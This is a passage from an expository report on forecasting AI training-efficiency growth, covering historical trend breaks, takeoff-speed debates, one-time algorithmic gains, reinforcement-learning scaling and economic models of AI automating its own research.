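A forecaster can also ask how often trends in other technologies have broken. AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends from about 21 areas, including ship size, bridge spans, explosives and chess programs. It measured the size of each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and was rising by 2 a year. A new record of 800 today would represent 100 years of progress in five years, so it would be 95 years early.

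The survey found 88 jumps of at least ten years, caused by 63 events. It called a jump large if it was 100 years or more, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the new point a definite departure from it, which the researchers judged by eye. Ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found that the average trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump. Such jumps still accounted for 14% of all progress in an average trend. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it regards these figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

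The 0.1% figure doesn't show that a break in AI efficiency is very unlikely, because the survey's thresholds are far too high for this question. If efficiency triples every year, it grows 59,000-fold in ten years and by a factor of about 5 × 10⁴⁷ in a century. A discovery that cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 100 overnight would equal only 4.2 years of progress, so the survey would not have counted it. The survey is good evidence against enormous overnight jumps but little evidence about the smaller breaks that would matter for AI.

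Grace's more useful finding here is that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in their rate of progress. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year until the discovery of a new ceramic material in 1987, and by 5.7 kelvin a year after that. Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years soon after it. These counts don't give a yearly chance of such a change, because the trends cover very different lengths of time, but they do show that a trend can change pace after a long record.

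In 14 of the 15 trends, at least one sharp change in pace coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern is real, a sudden gain in AI efficiency should raise the estimated chance of faster growth afterwards.

Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps on average, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. Several of the largest jumps came from crossing a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they had the range to cross it. When they first crossed in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Someone who followed both the speed and the range of aeroplanes could have predicted this jump.

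Training efficiency seems closer to the smoother kind of trend, because it combines many separate improvements and developers work on it directly. Neither of the two AI trends in the survey jumped ahead by even ten years. In chess, the largest visible departure was a 2008 program about four years ahead of the trend. The other trend was in image recognition, where the researchers had only two years of data from before AlexNet's result.

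The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researchers extend. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But ship size had already been growing faster than exponentially, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that faster trend.

### Trends that accelerate slowly

Computing is the usual example of steady exponential progress, but over a long enough period it has sped up. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, studied six measures of data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of which went back to the nineteenth century. Earlier researchers had described all six as roughly exponential. Nagy and colleagues instead fitted a more flexible curve,

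y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ),

where y is performance, t is time and the other letters are constants to estimate. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks in a straight line until it reaches zero, at which point performance would be infinite. The estimate of λ was negative in all six cases, by a statistically significant amount.

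Nagy and colleagues also tried two exponentials joined at a break, and a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. Both fitted about as well as the first curve, which reaches infinite performance on some date. The data could not single out one of the three, yet their forecasts were wildly different. The researchers warn that a good fit to past data is an unreliable guide to the future. The first curve's fit therefore doesn't mean that computing is heading for infinite performance, and the estimated dates for it were too uncertain to use.

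Twelve years of data on AI efficiency may be too few to distinguish steady exponential growth from growth that is slowly accelerating. Suppose a quantity follows a hyperbolic curve and is 100 years from the date at which it would become infinite. Its growth rate is inversely proportional to the time remaining, so over 12 years that rate rises by a factor of 100/88, or about 14%. The interval around Ho and colleagues' estimate is far too wide to reveal a change of that size. Slow acceleration would make little difference to a forecast for next year, though, and the six trends are no evidence that AI efficiency will speed up sharply.

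### AI help without visible acceleration

AI tools have helped AI researchers for years. *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress*, a post from 2022, lists cases going back to 2016, when developers were using neural networks to design other neural networks and to cut the cost of cooling data centres. By 2021, engineers could use GitHub Copilot to write code, and Google was using machine learning to optimise its AI chips. The post concludes that AI had already begun to improve itself, with people still doing the essential work.

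One reader argued that this should count against theories in which such feedback causes runaway growth. Before the fact, those theories allowed for two outcomes by 2022: growth might have taken off, or it might not have. A theory of steady growth allowed for only one. Since growth had not visibly taken off, the steady theory had given what happened a higher probability, and by Bayes' rule it should gain credibility:

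new odds = old odds × P(no take-off | steady theory) / P(no take-off | feedback theory).

The strength of this evidence depends on how early the feedback theory predicts a take-off. Suppose someone initially considers the two theories equally likely, and the probability of seeing no take-off so far is 100% under the steady theory. If that probability is only 20% under the feedback theory, the probability that the feedback theory is true falls from 50% to 17%. If it is 95%, the probability that the feedback theory is true falls only to 49%.

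A defender of fast take-off replied that the second case was the realistic one, because no fast take-off theory had predicted runaway growth from such minor help. Another reader objected that theories of a very sudden take-off expect AI to contribute little beforehand, so each useful tool that arrives without a take-off is some evidence against them. The defender answered that the theories disagree about how quickly the slope will change, not about how much AI will contribute at a given date. He thought the evidence was weak in any case, since recent events had surprised neither side.

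The reply that early help from AI was too small to show is plausible. If AI tools had made researchers 5% more productive and efficiency growth had risen in proportion, 3× a year would have become 3.17×, a change nobody could have detected in the data available in 2022. But the same reply means that those years of steady growth never tested the feedback theory, so its supporters can't claim them as a success. Steady growth becomes stronger evidence against the theory as AI does more of the research. Heavy use of AI in research with no acceleration at all would be hard to reconcile with the theory.

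### When the causes change

Laplace's rule assumes that the chance of a break is the same every year. That is a poor assumption if the cause of a possible break is growing. Years in which AI could barely write a working program provide little evidence about the effects of AI that can run experiments.

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends counting from when the event became much more likely. For example, the years before two countries had nuclear weapons are not evidence about the chance of nuclear war between them. If AI became able to speed up its own development only two years ago, then N is 2, and the rule gives a 1/4 chance of a break next year and 1/2 within three years. These figures are not credible, because the rule overestimates the chance of unprecedented events most when the record is short. But they show that the 1/14 estimate comes mostly from years in which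 one of the main proposed causes of a break was nearly absent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of dangers from advanced AI, makes the same point about computer chips. Transistor density doubled about every year and a half when human engineers did the work. Minds running a million times faster could do that much thinking in 47 seconds. They would still have to wait for factories and experiments, but there is no reason to expect the doubling time to stay the same, because it reflected a particular amount of effort applied to a particular problem.

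When the causes of a trend change, the trend can slow down as well as speed up. The base-rate argument is then weaker against either kind of break, so a forecaster has to examine the causes.

### The precedent of economic growth

Economic growth looks steady over the last century but very different over a longer period. Since about 1900, income per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year, with no sign of speeding up. But according to Tom Davidson's report on explosive growth for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and then only a few hundred to reach 3%.

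Davidson uses this history in what he calls the ignorance story. The growth rate has risen a great deal in the past, and nobody is sure why. Without a better understanding of the causes, 120 years of steady growth is too little evidence to rule out another rise. Laplace's rule supports this conclusion. After 120 steady years, it puts the chance of a break in the trend at 1/122 for the next year, but at 40% for the next 80 years.

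He also proposes a reason why growth stopped accelerating. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output again. From about 1880, families in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose, so extra output no longer led to extra people, and growth settled at a roughly constant rate. If AI systems could replace human workers, extra output would buy extra workers again, and growth could accelerate again.

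AI efficiency may likewise have grown steadily because part of a feedback loop is missing. A more efficient model doesn't create more human researchers, but it can make AI researchers cheaper to train and run.

The precedent has weaknesses, several of which Davidson acknowledges. Estimates of ancient output are very uncertain, and the researcher Ben Garfinkel reached a different conclusion about whether growth was accelerating before the Industrial Revolution. Many economists see a single large step up around that time rather than thousands of years of continuous acceleration. Davidson replies that anyone who rules out further steps has to explain why there won't be any. People have also automated parts of research and production for decades without growth speeding up. He thinks AI would change that only if it automated a much wider range of tasks, much more quickly.

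Even if the long-run pattern is real, it is evidence only that growth can speed up after a century of steadiness, not that AI efficiency will do so in any particular year. Davidson himself gave about a 30% chance that economic growth would exceed 30% a year at some point before 2100.

### Christiano against Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Yudkowsky have argued at length about how far to trust smooth trends. Christiano set out his view in the 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky replied in detail in a 2021 discussion published under both their names.

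Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky expects growth to stay at its present rate. Christiano predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, so he expects growth to speed up enormously, in visible stages. Yudkowsky thinks the economy could stay close to its usual trend until AI suddenly becomes powerful enough to overturn it.

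Christiano mainly argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already extremely useful. Likewise, systems that are mediocre at improving AI will come before systems that are great at it, and will already have sped up research. Investors have good reason to pay for these earlier systems, which should make the gaps between advances smaller.

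Yudkowsky accepts that there will be earlier versions but denies that they must have a proportionate effect. No cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. Chimpanzees have most of the biological machinery of the human brain but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world.

Christiano responds that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a small change could greatly improve it. AI developers, he argues, are always looking for such gains and will take the easy ones early. Yudkowsky considers this an argument from ignorance. He says Christiano gives a reason why AI might develop differently from human intelligence, then treats smooth progress as the default without arguing for it.

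He also uses nuclear chain reactions to show how a tiny difference in a feedback loop can matter. A reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 neutrons in the next generation, but grows without limit if each leads to 1.001. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has shrunk to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size and the second has grown about 22,000-fold.

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, his 2022 account of the dispute, Scott Alexander doubts the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction. Neutrons are lost with each generation, but discoveries in AI research don't disappear, so it is unclear what would correspond to a reaction that dies out. He mostly sides with Christiano. He writes that after a thousand miles of gently sloping plateau, the claim that a huge cliff lies just out of sight needs more evidence than the claim that the slope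 continues. A few smaller cliffs along the way would do little to change that.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. One reader of Alexander's account pointed out that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was roughly on trend in how well it predicted text. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, replied that this score had not indicated which new abilities would appear, and that a trend made of successive S-curves continues only if the next one arrives. Christiano offered to make gradualist predictions about any measure Yudkowsky considered important, including what people pay for AI. Both can be right on this point, because efficiency could improve at a constant rate while the abilities people care about arrive in jumps.

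Both arguments have missing steps. Christiano's holds only if usefulness rises roughly in line with technical progress and mediocre systems arrive years before great ones. Yudkowsky notes that mediocre systems would still come first if the gap were five days. Christiano's appeal to investment is stronger for training efficiency than for most measures, because developers already spend heavily on improving it. But competition to find improvements does not guarantee that each one will be small.

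Yudkowsky's examples show that thresholds exist in nature and technology, but they don't show whether AI research has one, where it would be, or whether AI would cross it quickly. His case for a sudden break from a steady trend requires that AI speed up research very little when it does most of a researcher's work, but enormously when it does all of it. Alexander thinks this is unlikely because interns in some laboratories already do much of the work and leave only the hardest problems to a professor.

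Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a way to test their disagreement because they expected similar things in the near term. They eventually bet on how soon AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Yudkowsky gave an early win a slightly higher chance than Christiano did. Christiano was not certain of his position, and put the probability of a fast take-off at about a third.

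## What a one-time gain in training efficiency does to the curve

A single discovery of a better method could push training efficiency above its trend, even without a permanent change in AI research. Developers would adopt the method over months or years, and the extra growth would end once they had all switched.

### A formula for the gain

Adoption tends to start slowly, speed up, and tail off as fewer developers are left to switch. The logistic function, s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), has this S shape. It rises from 0 to 1 and passes one half at x = 0. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) models the development of AI as a series of such curves, and lists earlier uses of them for tumours, epidemics, railways and the density of Intel's chips. Multiplying steady growth by a gain that follows this curve gives

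E(t) = E₀ · e^(gt) · M^(s((t − t₀)/τ)).

M is the full size of the gain, t₀ is the midpoint of its adoption and τ sets the speed. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency goes from 10% to 90% of the gain in about 4.4τ. Taking logarithms,

ln E = ln E₀ + gt + ln M · s((t − t₀)/τ).

The slope of the logistic function is s(1 − s), so the growth rate at any moment is

g + (ln M / τ) · s(1 − s).

The product s(1 − s) is largest at the midpoint, where it equals 1/4, so the growth rate peaks at g + ln M/(4τ). Long before and long after the midpoint, the product is close to zero and efficiency grows at close to its old rate g. After the gain, efficiency stays M times higher than it would have been.

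The table applies the formula to a trend of 3× a year.

| Gain M | τ in years | Time from 10% to 90% | Peak pace per year | Growth in the best 12 months | Years of trend progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.1 years | 9× | 7× | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1.1 years | 30× | 17× | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 4.4 years | 5.3× | 5.3× | 2.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 4.4 years | 9.5× | 9.3× | 4.2 |
| 59,000 | 1 | 4.4 years | 47× | 44× | 10 |

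Both tenfold gains add the same 2.1 years of progress, but the faster one looks like an explosion and the slower one like a few years of unusually good progress. Even the faster gain reaches its peak pace of 30× a year only for a moment, and a year after the midpoint the pace has fallen to 3.5×. A ten-year jump needs a gain of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000×, far more than anyone has attributed to a single innovation at the scales developers have used so far.

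Before the midpoint, a one-time gain can look like the start of runaway growth. While s is small, it rises almost exponentially, so the extra part of ln E does too. Efficiency then seems to be starting what *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes as doubly exponential growth, which lies between ordinary exponential growth and singular growth. The size of the gain is also hard to estimate from early data. With τ = 0.25, a tenfold gain centred on June and a hundredfold gain centred two months later follow nearly the same path at first.

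The formula assumes that ordinary progress continues at rate g after the discovery. If there is a limit to how efficient training can become, a discovery may only bring forward improvements that developers would have found later. Growth would then fall below g, and the lead over the old trend would shrink. A forecasting model that Epoch AI published in 2023 included such a limit, with a median of about 160,000 times the efficiency of the early 2020s. At 3× a year, efficiency would take about 11 years to grow that much. The limit came from an internal poll, so it is a guess, but assuming a permanent lead also requires a guess about how much further efficiency can improve.

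### What makes a gain visible

For the growth rate to double at its peak, ln M/(4τ) has to equal g. If F is the usual yearly factor, the gain needed is

M = F^(4τ).

If efficiency grows 3× a year, a threefold gain is enough when τ is three months, but a τ of one year requires an 81-fold gain. If it grows 10× a year, the required gains are 10-fold and 10,000-fold, so a single discovery must be larger to stand out when the trend is already faster.

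In his early 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei writes that every leading AI company regularly finds improvements that act like extra compute. Small gains of about 1.2× are frequent, 2× gains are less common, and very large gains of about 10× come "every once in a while". If efficiency grows 3× a year, these gains are worth two months, just under eight months and just over two years of progress. Only the largest could cause an obvious break in the curve, and only if developers adopted it quickly.

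The gain also has to come on top of the usual improvements. Amodei's main example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that attracted attention for its low training cost. He estimates that costs were already falling about 4× a year, and that the model was worse than American models developed a year earlier by the equivalent of roughly another 2× in cost. A model that cost one-eighth as much as those would therefore have been exactly on trend. Amodei was arguing for export controls and runs a competing company, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but it is still right to check whether the existing trend accounts for a gain before calling it a break.

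### The trend may already be a sum of S-curves

Six improvements of 1.2× a year multiply to about 3×, so small gains could produce the whole historical trend. One tenfold gain every 2.1 years could also produce it. If progress has always come from occasional large gains, the next big discovery will only continue the trend, and forecasters who add it to the trend count it twice.

Older research on growth curves supports this view of trends. *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of forecasting methods, points out that one large S-curve can be split into a cascade of smaller ones, so a field's progress can look smooth over long periods even when it is uneven over short ones.

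How lumpy depends on how long each gain takes to phase in. If gains of size M arrive every Δ years and nothing else contributes, the average growth rate is

g = ln M / Δ.

Suppose a tenfold gain arrives every 2.1 years. If τ is one year, the curves overlap so much that growth stays between 2.99× and 3.01× a year. If τ is three months, growth swings between 1.3× and 10× a year around the same long-run average. An observer who saw only one of those upswings could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the long-run trend had changed.

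Discoveries don't arrive on a schedule, either. If tenfold gains took effect immediately but came at random, averaging one every 2.1 years, about 62% of years would have no progress and 8% would have growth of 100× or more. If 1.2× gains arrived at random instead, growth in a typical year would be between about 2× and 5×. A line that is straight from year to year therefore implies many small gains, or large ones that spread slowly. The measured record is too noisy to show which, or even to show that the line is that straight.

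For the sum to be super-exponential, the gains have to get larger or the gaps between them shorter. Each pattern gives a different curve.

- Gains of 10×, 100× and 1,000×, and so on, at equal intervals raise the growth rate by the same amount each time. Growth speeds up indefinitely but never becomes infinite.
- Tenfold gains with gaps of 2.1 years, then a half of that, a third and a quarter, give doubly exponential growth. This doesn't reach infinity on any date either, because the gaps add up to an unlimited amount of time.
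- Tenfold gains with each gap a quarter shorter than the last give singular growth. Starting from a gap of 2.1 years, infinitely many gains would fit into 8.4 years.

*Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* describes a model of the last kind, which Coren originated and named "logistic escalation". According to the essay, though, real innovations vary so much in size and speed that the result would probably look like almost random fluctuations around the larger trend.

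The choice between these patterns can affect a forecast more than any measurement does. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* treats each generation of computing hardware as an S-curve and the whole sequence as super-exponential. If the sequence continues, computation becomes about 1,000 times cheaper by 2030, compared with about 10 times under a plain exponential. The larger figure depends on a new kind of hardware arriving in time, which the essay acknowledges may not happen.

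Three large gains in training efficiency have clear dates: the Transformer in 2017, the Chinchilla correction in 2022 and, in 2024, reasoning training, which teaches models to work through problems step by step. The gap between gains shrank from five years to two, but three events picked in hindsight can't establish a pattern. Estimates of their sizes are also too rough to show whether the gains are getting larger.

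### Gains that grow with compute

So far M has been a fixed number. Some methods help more in larger training runs. In Epoch AI's essay on software progress, Ho illustrates the difference with a chart of capability against training compute. An ordinary improvement shifts the line sideways, and a scale-dependent one makes it steeper. A simple formula for the second case is

M = (C/C₀)^a

where C is training compute, C₀ is the scale at which the new method only breaks even and a measures how quickly its advantage grows. Taking logarithms, ln M = a · ln(C/C₀). If compute grows at a continuous rate c, the method adds a · c to the growth rate of efficiency.

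Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of the Transformer with the older LSTM implies that a is about 0.35. If someone now found a method with the same exponent relative to today's best, and compute kept growing fivefold a year, the method would add 0.35 × 1.61 = 0.56 to the growth rate. A trend of 3× a year would become 5.3×. After five years, efficiency would be about 17 times higher than on the old trend, equivalent to 2.6 extra years of progress at the old rate.

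This faster growth would last only as long as compute kept growing, although on a chart it would look like a permanently faster exponential. If compute growth slowed to 2× a year, efficiency growth would fall to 3.8×. If compute stopped growing, efficiency growth would return to 3×, but developers would keep the advantage they had gained.

Such a method can also cause a jump when it first appears. If its break-even point is a thousand times below the largest runs of the day, then with a = 0.35 efficiency immediately rises elevenfold, and the faster growth follows. If the break-even point is at the frontier, there is no jump, and people may not notice for years that the line has become steeper.

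*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson et al., 2025) gives examples of both kinds of improvement. Three techniques that help at any size produced a combined gain of 3.5× on a model with 165 million parameters. The Transformer, by contrast, is worth 10–50× at large scale, according to the paper. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, seemed unimportant when its inventors tested it on small models in 2019, but became valuable once models were large enough for memory to be a problem. Josephson's team ran its own tests at only one small scale and otherwise relied on published results, so the distinction between the two kinds is better supported than the exact sizes of the gains.

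This kind of growth counts as progress only relative to the older method. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, for very large runs, the benefit of Chinchilla scaling over the earlier Kaplan advice grows roughly with the square root of compute. If compute grew fivefold a year, measured efficiency would therefore more than double every year. But nobody would still be following the Kaplan advice in 2026. Forethought considers the importance of scale-dependent methods weak evidence that past rates of progress are a poor guide to future ones.

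### Growth spurts from improving one part

A lasting speed-up in one part of the work can also produce only a one-time gain overall. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to help more with some parts of model training than with others, and they call the result a "growth spurt". In their example, training requires two processes whose compute costs add up:

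1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts. If A₂ became infinite, the second term would vanish and A would equal A₁, so overall efficiency can never exceed A₁, the efficiency of the part that AI isn't improving.

Suppose each part uses 50 units of compute and normally becomes three times as efficient every year. From year 0, AI helps developers improve part 2 by 30× a year, while part 1 continues to improve by 3×.

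| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for part 1 | 50 | 16.7 | 5.6 | 1.85 |
| Compute for part 2 | 50 | 1.7 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Total | 100 | 18.3 | 5.6 | 1.85 |
| Overall gain over previous year | – | 5.5× | 3.3× | 3.0× |

The growth rate of part 2 has tripled permanently, but overall growth is nearly back to normal in the second year. This leaves a permanent twofold lead, equal to less than eight months of progress. If part 2 had used 90 of the 100 units, overall growth would have been 16× in the first year, 5.2× in the second and 3.2× in the third, and the lead would have approached tenfold.

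This happens because improving part 2 helps less as its share of compute shrinks. In this example, a 1% improvement in part 2 raises overall efficiency by 0.5% at the start, 0.09% a year later and 0.01% the year after that. To keep the faster pace, AI would have to start speeding up part 1 as well.

Cunningham and colleagues add that some parts, such as the share of a chip's capacity that developers can use, have low upper limits. They suggest that AI will help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making a trained model run faster, and less in designing new architectures, where a proper test takes many. They present this as a guess from first principles and ask AI companies to record which kinds of improvement benefit most from AI.

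The example assumes that the costs are separate and that both parts are necessary. If developers can redesign training to need less of part 1, the limit changes. Still, the example shows that a large improvement to one component, such as a tenfold faster chip program, does not necessarily make training ten times as efficient.

### The Transformer as a test case

The Transformer is the best-documented candidate for a large one-time gain. Estimates of its advantage around 2017 include 10–50× (Josephson), 60× (Ho and colleagues) and 77× (Gundlach and colleagues, by extrapolation). At 3× a year, a 60-fold gain equals 3.7 years of progress.

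The Transformer's 60-fold gain is also a large part of the trend behind the 3× figure. The estimated total gain from 2014 to 2023 was about 22,000-fold. Without the Transformer, it would have been 367-fold, or 1.9× a year. A forecaster who expects 3× a year is therefore already assuming another Transformer, or an equally large gain, about every nine years. If gains of that size came every four and a half years instead, the average would rise to 4.8× a year.

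With an underlying trend of 1.9× a year, the formula gives a peak of about 15× a year if τ was six months and about 5× if it was one year. Even 5× a year should have been a noticeable acceleration. That fits the much faster progress that Ho and colleagues found after 2017, though their data were sparse.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. If so, developers got part of the gain only as they built larger models, which would have spread it over more years and lowered the peak rate of improvement.

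### Scaling up reinforcement learning

Reasoning models provide a more recent test. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries to solve problems and software rewards it for success. OpenAI used RL to train o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and released a preview in September 2024. Other companies soon released their own reasoning models.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the gain as the extra ordinary training compute the previous model would have needed to match the new one. Ho and his co-author Arden Berg fitted a curve relating compute to test scores for older OpenAI models, then read off the compute that would correspond to o1's score. On a set of difficult science questions, o1 performed as if GPT-4o, its probable base model, had received about nine times more compute. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models they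 studied used less than 20% more. A similar comparison of two Anthropic models gave a central estimate of about 10×, with a range from 1× to 100×.

That is a large gain, but not all of it came from training. The Anthropic comparison suggests that about half came from letting the model think longer when it answers. On a logarithmic scale, half of a tenfold gain is a factor of 3.2, or just over a year of progress at 3× a year. Extended thinking made the newer Anthropic model produce 10 to 20 times more text, so the extra computation each time someone uses the model offsets part of the saving in training. The benefit was especially large in mathematics, but about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement.

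This boost will probably be temporary because developers can scale up RL from a very small budget only once. Amodei said in early 2025 that companies were still spending so little on RL that raising the amount from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. They were already working to spend hundreds of millions or billions. Going from $0.1 million to $1 billion takes only four tenfold increases. The first adds less than $1 million to a training budget in the tens of millions, but the last adds $900 million. Once RL takes up much of the budget, another tenfold increase in RL requires nearly ten times as much total compute.

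*METR Time Horizons* applies this reasoning to the length of task that AI models can complete, or their time horizon. It reports that time horizons grew about 3× a year before 2024 and about 10× a year in 2024–2025. It attributes this speedup largely to scaling up RL and expects growth to return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every 7 gives 3.4 extra doublings, so horizons end up about 11 times longer than on the old trend, which puts them two years ahead of it. This corresponds to M = 11 and τ of about half a year in the formula for a one-time gain.

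This M is a gain in time horizons, not in training efficiency. Before the speed-up, compute was growing 3–4× a year and efficiency about 3×, so effective compute was growing about 10× a year while time horizons grew a little over 3×. At those rates, a tenfold gain in efficiency would add only one year of progress in time horizons. Either RL went on to contribute much more than it had in the early reasoning models, or something else also helped. The essay points out that compute costs did not rise faster during these two years, which makes better methods or data a likelier explanation than higher spending. Similarly, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a September 2025 analysis that found OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

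Whether this counts as a break depends on which gains are considered part of the usual trend. A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that reasoning training inflates the measured trend, because later models are more likely to have had it. Scher replied that the same could be said of the Transformer, and that algorithmic progress consists of such changes. He allowed that the comparison might be unfair when one model uses far more compute to answer. His reply is right for a long-run average, which should include occasional large gains. But it is a poor reason to project the 2024–2025 rate over the next decade, because that would assume another gain as large as the one from reasoning training every couple of years.

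Some forecasters expect a larger slowdown than a return to the old pace. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, split capability into contributions from the base model and from reasoning, and give each its own S-curve. They also fitted a single S-curve to METR's data and found that its steepest point had already passed. Their model has no underlying steady exponential, so progress levels off unless a new S-curve begins. *METR Time Horizons* assumes that the old exponential resumes. Data from the steep part of a curve can't distinguish these accounts, because both predict slower growth after it.

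The evidence on whether the boost has faded is mixed. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that progress looked slower after o3, a 2025 reasoning model, when they plotted the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The usual plot, which uses a 50% success rate, showed no clear slowdown. One of the time-horizon research's main authors wrote for METR in January 2026 that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, a pace of 11× a year, but that many people overstate the precision of these measurements. Soon afterwards, a METR researcher wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that forecasts of software skills made in mid-January already seemed much too conservative.

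METR's later assessment of Anthropic also found faster progress in the year to October 2026 than in the year before, so the predicted slowdown had not reached Anthropic by then. RL was not necessarily still providing the boost, because AI's help with research could have replaced RL's contribution as it faded.

### Where another large gain could come from

One candidate is already in use. According to *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), some models now keep improving when they spend far more compute on a task than they ever did in training. Tillman expects this to speed up AI progress. It makes trained models more capable, but as with reasoning models, some of the improvement requires extra compute each time the model runs.

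A much larger gain could come from sample efficiency, which is how little data a model needs to learn something. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that developers have made much progress on it in recent years, and thinks they have mostly given models more and better data. A method that let a model of the same size learn as much from a hundredth of the data would cut training compute about 100-fold, equal to 4.2 years of progress at 3× a year or two years at 10×. The gain would show up as an obvious break in the curve if developers could add the method to existing training runs within a few months, but it could look like a modest rise in the trend if the method worked only for new designs that took years to scale up.

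## When AI doing AI research makes growth speed up

A one-time gain stops adding to growth once developers have adopted it. Growth stays faster, or keeps speeding up, only if some input to research also keeps growing. AI could be that input, because more efficient training gives developers better or cheaper models, which can help them find the next improvement. Whether this speeds up growth depends on how quickly new improvements get harder to find.

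### Jones's research equation

Most work on this problem starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to training efficiency A, it is

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β).

R is research effort, which combines researchers with the compute they use, and δ is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g = δ · R^λ / A^β.

The equation allows for two kinds of diminishing returns. If λ is below 1, doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress, because people working at the same time repeat some of each other's work. If β is above 0, progress gets harder as efficiency rises, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Tadepalli gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which helped a great deal but can only be discovered once.

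Suppose that λ and β both equal 1 and that efficiency is tripling every year. If developers stopped adding researchers and compute, efficiency would rise by the same absolute amount each year. The growth rate would fall from 1.1 (3× a year) to 0.52 (1.7× a year) after one year and to 0.26 (1.3× a year) after three.

To keep the growth rate constant, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. Taking growth rates, this means

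g = (λ/β) · (growth rate of research effort).

The ratio λ/β is the return to research. A return of 1 means that efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Research effort has grown fast. Tadepalli reports that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3× a year, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3× a year. According to Jones's equation, the line on the efficiency chart stayed straight because developers kept adding people and compute, and it would have flattened if they had stopped.

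### Letting AI supply the labour

Suppose AI systems can now do all the research. The amount of AI labour depends on how much compute is available to run them, K, and on how much research each unit of compute produces. If the second quantity is proportional to efficiency, then R = cKA, where c is a constant. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β and k = δ(cK)^λ.

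While compute is fixed, k is constant and the growth rate is kA^(r−1). If r is above 1, every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, growth slows.

The letter r has different meanings in the literature, most often the return to research, λ/β. Here r always means the exponent in the equation above. Both quantities equal 1 when λ = β and exceed 1 exactly when λ > β, but their values usually differ when λ ≠ β.

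Growth speeds up, even as ideas get harder to find, if the research needed for each doubling of efficiency rises more slowly than the number of AI researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles and the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers and the number needed keeps rising by half, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months.

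Going from efficiency to labour requires an assumption, because A measures the efficiency of *training* a model, while the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to *run* one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that more efficient training may instead give developers a more capable model. They also assume that the resulting gain in research labour is proportional to efficiency, but call this assumption potentially questionable.

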